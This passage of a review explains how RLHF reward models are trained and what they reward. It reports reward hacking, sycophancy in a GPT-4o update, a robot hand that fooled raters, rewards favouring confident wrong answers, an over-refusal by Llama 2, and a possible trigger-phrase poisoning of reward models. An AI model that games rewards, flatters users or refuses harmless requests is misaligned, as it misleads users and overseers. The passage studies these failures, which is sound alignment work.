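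Developers dropped the critic partly to save computing resources and partly because they considered its predictions unreliable and its training unstable. Li and colleagues dispute the second reason. When they made several updates from the same batch of answers, training failed because the policy became either too repetitive or too random. With one update per batch, training was stable for hundreds of steps, and the critic learned to predict quite accurately which maths answers would be correct.

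### Where the time goes

Li and colleagues also timed each part of a PPO step with a 4-billion-parameter policy on eight A100s. Each step used 1,024 answers to maths problems, with a limit of 5,120 tokens per answer.

| Part of the step | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 181 |
| Recomputing the policy's probabilities | 43 |
| Critic's predictions | 38 |
| Updating the policy | 160 |
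| Updating the critic | 151 |
| Other work | 6 |
| Whole step | 582 |

These figures include neither a reward model nor a reference policy, because a program checked the answers and there was no KL penalty. A 4-billion-parameter reward model would read every answer once, which is almost the same work the critic does when it makes its predictions, so it should take about 38 seconds. A reference policy should take about 43 seconds. The whole step would then last 663 seconds, and the reward model would take up less than 6% of it. Without the critic, as in GRPO, the step would last 474 seconds, and the reward model would take up 8%.

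Writing answers takes longer than scoring them because each new token depends on the ones before it. The model has to run once for every token, reading its parameters from memory each time, whereas it can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that writing took more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 70% when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and says a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically needs 15 to 20 minutes to write the answers for a single step.

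The proportion depends heavily on the length of the answers. Cheng and colleagues trained their models first on short arithmetic problems and then on a mixture of longer tasks:

| Training run | Length limit (tokens) | Share of time spent writing |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 30B model, short answers | 4,096 | 23% |
| Li and colleagues, 4B model | 5,120 | 31% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B model, short answers | 4,096 | 37% |
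| Cheng and colleagues, 8B model, long answers | 16,384 | 81% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 30B model, long answers | 16,384 | 87% |

In the 8-billion-parameter run with long answers, writing the answers took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step. Cheng and colleagues scored answers with fixed rules, which took almost no time, so writing would take up a slightly smaller share of the step with a learned reward model.

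Much of the time spent generating answers is wasted, because an update can't start until the longest answer in the batch is finished, and most of the hardware is nearly idle in the meantime. In a million real chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues examined, half the answers had at most 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. Wang and colleagues moved unfinished answers from busy GPUs to idle ones. In one example, moving five answers raised total output from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second. They also used a small model to draft several tokens ahead, which the policy then checked in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues began updating the policy with the short answers and left the long ones for later, which cut the idle share of generation time from 74% to less than 6%.

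Sheng and colleagues built HybridFlow to reduce the time spent moving a policy's parameters between GPUs. The parameters have to move because writing responses and updating the policy can require different arrangements. On eight GPUs, updating a 7-billion-parameter policy may work best with the model split into eight pieces, but writing is faster with four copies of the model, each split into two. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, switching between arrangements means moving 140 GB every round, which can take over a third of the time if writing and updating happen on separate GPUs.

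Older systems each used one fixed layout for placing the models on GPUs. DeepSpeed-Chat put all four models on the same GPUs and ran them in turn, while OpenRLHF gave each model its own GPUs, which sat idle during other stages. HybridFlow can use either layout or a mixture, and it needs much less communication to move the policy's parameters. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, it processed between 1.5 and 20.6 times as much text per second as the existing systems, so the price of a training run depends on the software as well as the algorithm.

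Failed runs add to the compute used for training. Cheng and colleagues spent 1,697 GPU-hours on the reinforcement learning that produced their two final models, and another 775 on three failed attempts. In two of those, the policy's answers lost much of their variety, and the third ran out of memory. Reinforcement learning for the final models took about six times as many GPU-hours as supervised fine-tuning and DPO combined.

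For a small policy, though, even this is cheap compared with human labels. The 300-step PPO run that Li and colleagues timed took 388 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $780, or the price of some 136 comparisons at the Llama 2 rate. Computing becomes a larger share of the cost as policies get larger and answers longer, because both make every step slower, while the price of a comparison doesn't depend on the size of the policy.

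### When scoring becomes expensive

The estimate of 6 to 8% for scoring is for a reward model as large as the policy. Sheng and colleagues note that developers sometimes pair a 7-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and a critic of 70 billion parameters each. With the same bytes per parameter as before, the frozen reward model would take 140 GB, more than the 112 GB for the policy in training. The critic would take 1,120 GB, so dropping the critic would save far more memory than shrinking the reward model.

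Scoring time also grows with the size of the reward model. If the reward model in Li and colleagues' set-up had 40 billion parameters, ten times as many as the policy, it would need about 380 seconds to score each batch. The rest of a GRPO step would take about 436 seconds, so scoring would take up nearly half of the step. Nvidia researchers used a similar ratio for Nemotron-Cascade, training an 8-billion-parameter policy with the 72-billion-parameter reward model that had done best in their tests.

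A judge that reasons before giving a verdict also needs more compute because it has to generate text. If it is the same size as the policy and writes as many tokens about each answer as the answer contains, scoring takes about as long as generating the answers did. In Li and colleagues' example, that would be 181 seconds instead of 38. The same problem arises with judges that write out their reasoning as they work through a rubric. Comparing eight answers to a prompt in pairs can require as many as 28 verdicts.

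### Reusing a public reward model

A team can avoid paying for labels by downloading a reward model that someone else has trained. Chang and colleagues did this for Rufus-Air, a language model they built from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public pretrained model that has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token. They trained Rufus-Air in eight stages with public or synthetic data and no new human labels. They put RLHF last because they considered a learned reward the easiest kind for a policy to exploit and wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it.

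Chang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that is free to download. They took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, but did not use its human preference labels during training. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, the Skywork model scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. A linear penalty lowered the scores of overlong answers, but only when those scores were positive. This training ran on eight machines with eight GPUs each, plus one machine for the reward model, so scoring used a ninth of the machines. Supervised fine-tuning had used 64 machines for about 13 days.

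The RLHF stage improved open-ended answers. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks that Chang and colleagues monitored during this stage changed by no more than 1.3 points.

They had to choose the prompts carefully to get this result, and they report three failures. Training on all of HH-RLHF, including examples with empty or defective answers, made the policy noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding and following instructions. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably. The reward rose slowly, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Prompts with complex constraints and tasks using tools were also unsuitable,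 because the reward model couldn't tell whether an answer met all the requirements.

These failures fit Malik and colleagues' advice against downloading a finished reward model. Chang and colleagues got a good result from a downloaded model, but only by restricting training to prompts it could handle. On creative writing, Rufus-Air still trailed the original developers' trained version of GLM-4.5-Air, which won 60.3% of its comparisons. Chang and colleagues say they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

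## What do reward models turn out to reward?

A reward model's accuracy measures how often it picks the right answer, but doesn't show which features of an answer raised the score. To find out, researchers alter answers and see how the score changes, or score a very large number of answers and look for patterns. The best-documented result is about length.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's improvement comes from longer answers. They trained a reward model on each of three sets of comparisons, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy with PPO. For WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. The Stack comparisons came from votes on technical question-and-answer sites. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions to make one worse. Training lengthened the average answer on all three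 sets, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared scores within each group before and after training. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

| Dataset | How often the labels favoured the longer answer | Correlation between length and score | Share of the gain in score not due to length |
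|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The 2% figure is unreliable because the WebGPT answers grew so much longer during training that few groups contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On Stack, the answers were already near the length limit before training, so the policy could gain little by writing more.

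Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A set of OpenAI models, standing in for human judges, preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. Any bias these judges may have towards long answers can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT, and those won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

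The labels on WebGPT favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. The loss partly explains this. If a reward model could learn only about length from these comparisons, it would fit them best by scoring the longer answer in each pair about 0.23 higher, which corresponds to a predicted probability of σ(0.23) = 0.557 that the longer answer is preferred. That describes the weak preference accurately, but the longer answer would always score higher, so a policy trained on the score would always gain by writing more.

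The real WebGPT reward model was close to this. When Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing the data worked much better on Stack. The policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

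### Lists, jargon and flattery

A correlation can't show whether a reward model favours length itself or something else that long answers tend to contain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues therefore altered one feature at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewrites, they differed mainly in that feature. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 such pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority choices with the scores of four public reward models, all trained on a collection of comparisons from the company Skywork.

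The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models were closer to people on lists and flattery. They scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. They favoured the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Three chat models acting as judges were further from people on flattery, choosing the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time.

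Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained a list, that answer was labelled better 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, even though people who saw the same answer with and without jargon usually chose the plain version. The reward models didn't exaggerate the preference in the labels, but they probably attributed some of it to jargon when it was due to other merits of those answers, such as more expert content.

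Length seems to be different, because the labels in the training data don't obviously explain why the reward models favoured longer answers. Length had about the same relation to those labels as to people's choices in the controlled test, where people leaned towards the shorter version. Across all five features, the presence of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

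Like ranking accuracy, these percentages ignore how far apart two scores are. People also disagreed often. The agreement rate for length implies that all three judges made the same choice on only about one pair in six. The overall lean towards shorter answers is still clear, but a mismatch between a reward model and the majority on a single pair may mean little.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by training the reward models further on 1,500 examples, which they made by adding length, jargon or vagueness to the losing answer in existing comparisons. The models then scored the longer version higher 45.2% of the time and the version with jargon higher about 23% of the time, while their average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. Similar training against lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued, did not bring their preferences closer to people's choices.

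### What the corrections leave behind

Standard training still produces a preference for length. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model's scores correlated at 0.488 with answer length. Developers of leading reward models now choose their data to prevent this, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one on school maths problems. For each problem they had a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length, and a version of the correct answer padded to nearly three times its length. Padding made the older model more likely to score the correct answer above the incorrect one, but made several of the newer models less likely to.

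When the correct answer began with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy also fell, by an average of 22.6%. All five scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong answers more often than not, which could train a policy to give wrong answers confidently.

Fein and colleagues also tested reward models for flattery. They took questions on which a model had given the correct option the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The older model had the highest rate, but one of the recent ones reached 58%.

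Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the vectors that a reward model produced just before its final layer for answers with a given feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average for answers without it. The difference is a direction in the model's internal representation. Removing that direction from every vector reduced the effects of length and hedging, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point. The method failed for flattery, because it also made the reward models less likely to favour the user's answer when the user was right.

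These tests require researchers to suspect a feature in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to automate the search by training a model to explain a reward model's preferences from how its scores change when answers are altered. Few researchers have studied the internal workings of reward models, a field that *reward-lens* (2026) calls "almost non-existent". One obstacle is that the usual tools for studying language models rely on the layer that produces next-token probabilities, and a reward model replaces that layer with one that outputs a single score.

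### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided having to choose features by scoring every possible one-token answer to a question. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave the reward model each token in its vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the tokens by score. The tokens include word fragments and pieces of computer code. A reward model built from Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them, and one built from Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. This method, called *exhaustive token search*, is certain to find the best- and worst-scoring one-token answers. It isn't practical for longer answers, because a second token would raise the number of possible answers for Llama to about 16 billion.

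They applied it to ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Two of these came from the same developer, but the one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built from Llama to variants of "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of code.

Words for minority groups also appeared near the bottom of both lists. Christian and colleagues think this is a side effect of training for harmlessness, because those words often appear in rejected answers. In a separate search for answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to questions about the greatest thing ever and to questions about the worst. So at least one reward model seems to penalise mentioning the group regardless of the question.

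Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human opinion using a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. A typical reward model ranked two random items in the same order as the visitors about 64% of the time, and two reward models gave the same order about 78% of the time. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the website asked only which item they ranked higher.

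Most of the reward models also gave higher scores to more common words. For the question about the worst thing ever, this held for eight of the ten models even after allowing for how positive or negative each word was. Word frequency has nothing to do with whether an answer is good, but language models learn it in pretraining. This suggests that some of what a reward model rewards comes from pretraining.

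### Values inherited from the pretrained model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the difference between "love" and "freedom" in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used a psychologists' dictionary of words for *agency*, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and *communion*, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). They used the same ten reward models to score these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best or greatest thing and half about the worst.

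On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so the rankings depended on the question as well as the words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

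Christian and colleagues also tested five kinds of moral words. On positive questions, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. On negative questions, the difference between the two groups clearly reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, it kept the same direction, so it may reflect a preference for the words themselves more than a value.

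The public reward models differ in size, training data and methods, as well as in the language models they started from. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore checked the language models themselves. As answers to the positive questions, agency words had a higher probability relative to other words in Llama 3.2 3B than in Gemma 2 2B, while communion words had a higher relative probability in Gemma. This was true of both the chat versions and the pretrained versions, which had no training on preferences.

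They also worked out what reward would turn one language model into the other. Reversing the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective gives the score that would change a model π₁ into a model π₂:

r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + constant

This formula gives extreme scores to meaningless tokens that neither model would write. Christian and colleagues therefore dropped the constant and β, and multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two models' probabilities for the token. For example, if Gemma answered "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%, the result would be 0.25 × log 4, or 0.35. If the probabilities were one in a trillion and one in a billion, the logarithm would be larger, but the result would be almost zero.

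Under a reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Can more comparisons remove the difference?

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference training removes the difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. When they used about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap narrowed at first, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained.

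They then trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. More data reduced the gap, and closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. At the estimated Llama 2 price, that many new human comparisons would cost about $570,000.

A third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma, and training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between it and the other two. A gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another developer had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and may have preserved its values too.

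These experiments used only small models and trained them with LoRA; training the whole network might have removed more of the difference. They also tracked only agency and communion, so other differences could remain even if the gap on those two closed. They tested one-word answers, but reward models normally score whole answers, in which accuracy and clarity may matter far more than a slight preference for one word over another.

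### How far do these preferences reach the policy?

Policies clearly pick up length and format biases from reward models. Singhal and colleagues' policies wrote longer answers, and the policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for helpfulness overused lists. The evidence on flattery is weaker. Several studies have found that it increases after RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of them only observed the increase and could not show whether the learned reward or the training algorithm caused it.

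A more direct test is to put a known bias into the labels and check whether the policy learns it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, did this with gender stereotypes. They asked a language model to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and varied only the person's name and pronouns. They then changed some of the preference labels to favour the stereotyped recommendation and trained ordinary neural reward models on the altered data. They used each reward model to select the best of several candidate answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers.

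The more labels Gaebler and colleagues changed, the more often the policy recommended jobs that fitted gender stereotypes. It also began to recommend films along gender lines, although its training had covered only jobs. The results were similar for three policies. This shows that a bias in the labels can pass through a reward model and spread to another subject. However, the researchers introduced the bias deliberately, and they trained the policies to imitate selected answers, not by reinforcement learning.

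No comparable test exists for the values that reward models inherit from pretraining. Christian and colleagues argue that these values should affect the policy because they appear in the highest-scoring answers, but they didn't train any policies. The policy also starts from a pretrained model with its own tendencies, and the KL penalty keeps it close to that model. A Gemma policy trained with a Gemma-based reward model could therefore get the same preference from both sources. Researchers could isolate the reward model's effect by training two copies of the same starting model, one with a Llama-based reward model and the other with a Gemma-based one fitted to the same comparisons, and then asking each copy whether someone should leave their family and friends for a better job.

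## Does a learned reward weaken people's control over the model's behaviour?

People would have direct control over a model's behaviour if they could state what they want, train the model to follow that statement, and predict the effects of changing it. In RLHF, they can convey what they want only through labellers' choices and a reward model's predictions of those choices. Critics argue that people lose some control at each step.

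Three papers set out most of the argument. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates the faults that better practice could fix from those that no form of RLHF could fully remove. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) examines the assumptions that RLHF took from economics and control theory. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) argues that developers treat training the reward model, training the policy and evaluating the result as separate jobs, and too readily assume that success at one carries over to the next.

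### From a wish to a score

A developer hires the labellers and writes their instructions, but the labellers' judgements can differ from what the developer wants, or the network can fail to learn those judgements accurately.

Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of towards the object, because the viewers couldn't tell the difference. Even if a reward model had predicted these people's choices perfectly, the hand would still have failed to grasp the object.

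Similarly, in another study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's text summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time. Casper and colleagues count this among the faults that RLHF can't fully remove. The reward model learns what people approve of, so a policy can get a higher reward by sounding confident when it is wrong.

The network can also learn the wrong pattern from sound choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that current methods often learn features that merely accompany the real causes of people's feedback. The reward models that overvalued jargon seem to have done this. Lambert and Calandra mention a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Meta is very unlikely to have wanted that refusal, but Lambert and Calandra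 offer it as an illustration and don't trace it to the reward model. Llama 2's other safety training could have caused it.

How much these errors matter depends on whether they are random. Suppose labellers choose as the developer would on 80% of pairs, and the reward model correctly predicts 75% of the labellers' choices. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the reward model orders 65% of pairs as the developer would: 60% because neither erred, and 5% because two errors cancelled out. But if the labellers' errors are random, a reward model trained on enough choices can average them out and match the developer's wishes better than a typical labeller does. Averaging doesn't correct errors that all the labellers share, such as overlooking the same invented facts.

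The main reply is that developers often have no better way to specify the behaviour they want. Nobody has a formula for a backflip or a tactful letter, so a developer who trains a reward model for either gives up no direct control. Casper and colleagues list the ability to convey goals without writing a reward function as an advantage of RLHF, and say that RLHF can leave less room for a policy to exploit the reward than a hand-written formula would.

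### One number for many people and aims

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick object that a reward model is at best "compressing a multi-reward environment to a single function representation". Reinforcement learning developed around problems with a clear measure of success, such as minimising energy use. To justify treating preferences the same way, researchers can cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that a numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if they meet certain consistency conditions. But the proof covers only one individual. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, have proved that no method can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness. Lambert and colleagues add that preferences change over time, and may shift while a labeller works through a long series of examples.

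A single score also doesn't show how the reward model weighs different qualities. Suppose one answer rates 9 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and another rates 6 and 7. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for warmth, the totals are 6.2 and 6.4, so the warmer answer wins. A developer who wants a blunter assistant could change the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, and the more accurate answer would win, 6.9 to 6.3. An ordinary reward model has no separate weights for accuracy and warmth. The balance between them is spread over billions of parameters, and the developer has to shift it by changing the comparisons and training again.

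Some of this is avoidable. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which let it adjust the balance between the two. Developers can also correct a reward model with a modest amount of new data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for length and jargon with 1,500 examples. These edits are indirect, and developers have to test whether they worked.

Other trade-offs, such as how frank an answer should be, would exist even without a reward model, because a policy can give only one answer at a time and someone or something has to decide what it is. The more serious complaint is about who decides. According to Casper and colleagues, about half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI also selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically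 biased after RLHF, though they say the exact cause is unclear.

Early supporters of reward modelling presented it as neutral between ethical views, because a developer could collect feedback from anyone. Lambert and colleagues reply that the organisation building the product is then responsible for saying whose preferences it used and how it weighed them. They also question whether a reward model contains only the preferences in its training data, and Christian and colleagues have since shown that reward models also inherit values from pretraining.

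### Answers unlike any that people compared

Labellers see a limited set of prompts and compare a limited number of answers for each. Lambert and Calandra point out that this data doesn't match what end users do. The reward model scores everything else by extrapolation, and no one chose those scores.

Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between collecting feedback efficiently and including long conversations in the data. Suppose a labeller needs two minutes to compare answers to a single question, but twenty minutes to compare two long conversations. In 300 hours, labellers could make 9,000 short comparisons or 900 long ones. A developer on a budget will tend to buy the short ones, and so know less about how the reward model scores the later parts of a conversation. Lambert and colleagues mention reports of chat models whose tone changed troublingly over a single conversation.

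A dishonest labeller could also prefer harmful answers whenever a certain rare phrase appears in the prompt, which might teach the reward model to do the same. Tests on ordinary comparisons would probably miss this, because they would seldom contain the phrase. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how practical such an attack would be.

Overoptimisation makes extrapolation errors matter more. Lambert and Calandra add that developers use extra computing power to look for stable runs in which the reward keeps rising, because they assume a rising reward means a better model.

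People regain some control by making new comparisons of the policy's own answers, but they can only correct behaviour after the policy has learned it and they have seen it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Most companies now use several rewards at once, and changing one can alter the effect of the others. The clearest public example began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

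OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI uses a set of reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects the model's behaviour.

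The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

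A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that do little harm separately can do much more together. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the users' signal gives the frank answer 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is the primary score plus w times the users' score. The reference policy writes the two answers equally often, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. The best policy under the training objective then behaves as follows:

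| Weight of the users' signal (w) | Frank answer's lead in total reward | How often the policy flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 40% |
| 1.0 | −0.10 | 73% |

Two changes that each add 0.4 to w would raise the rate of flattery from 0.2% to 4% separately and to 40% together. Even at 40%, the frank answer has the higher total reward, so a developer who checked only which answer scored higher would see no problem. The result would be the same if fixed rules supplied both scores, because it depends on optimising the sum of the rewards, not on learning them from people.

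OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

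OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, but training failed to apply that guidance, and changing the rewards didn't have the effect OpenAI had predicted. In both respects OpenAI lacked direct control. But in its account, which is an early assessment, OpenAI doesn't say whether either signal came from a reward model fitted to paid labellers' comparisons. If the primary signal did, a reward model had been restraining the flattery.

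Lambert predicted this kind of reward soon after the release of GPT-4. In Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, he wrote that chatbot companies would start to optimise for what users do, such as whether they close the tab or ask for another answer. He argued that a model built on such behaviour doesn't model people's preferences any more than the one that selects videos on TikTok does.

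### The goblins

A reward can also change behaviour in situations where developers never applied it. OpenAI describes an example in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain it. It found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4.

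At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference.

To find the rest, OpenAI took answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with these words. That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured them.

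OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in answers with that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. For example, if mentions had tripled from 3% to 9% of Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 0.04% to 0.12% of other answers.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reused answers written by its models as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

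OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 was never released with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, discouraging such mentions.

There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words. The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is a little weaker, because it rests mainly on two rates that rose together. OpenAI doesn't report training a copy of the model without that reward, which would have been a firmer test. It also doesn't say what kind of reward this was. The reward might have come from a network fitted to human comparisons, or from a language model scoring answers against a written description of the personality.

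Developers sometimes want a reward to affect behaviour beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios meant to encourage beneficial traits also improved behaviour in areas the training hadn't covered. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their training data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. A developer can't write a scenario for every situation a model will meet, so the effects of training have to spread to some extent to be useful. But developers can't easily predict which habits will spread or how far.

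### What developers can check and outsiders can't

Developers can, however, test a reward model before it affects any policy, which gives them a form of control that training directly on examples doesn't. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick suggest comparing its scores for harmful and neutral texts, searching for strings with unexpectedly high or low scores, and checking that scores stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. These tests are simpler than testing a chatbot, because the output is a number rather than text that someone has to interpret.

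A developer worried about flattery, for instance, could add a compliment to each of a thousand answers and score them again. If the compliments raised the scores, the developer could retrain the reward model, replace it or reduce its weight before paying to train a policy. OpenAI's goblin audit used much the same method, but only after the habit had appeared. To run it earlier, someone would have had to suspect the habit in advance. Even a reward model that passes every test may train a policy badly, since benchmark scores were only weakly linked to PPO results.

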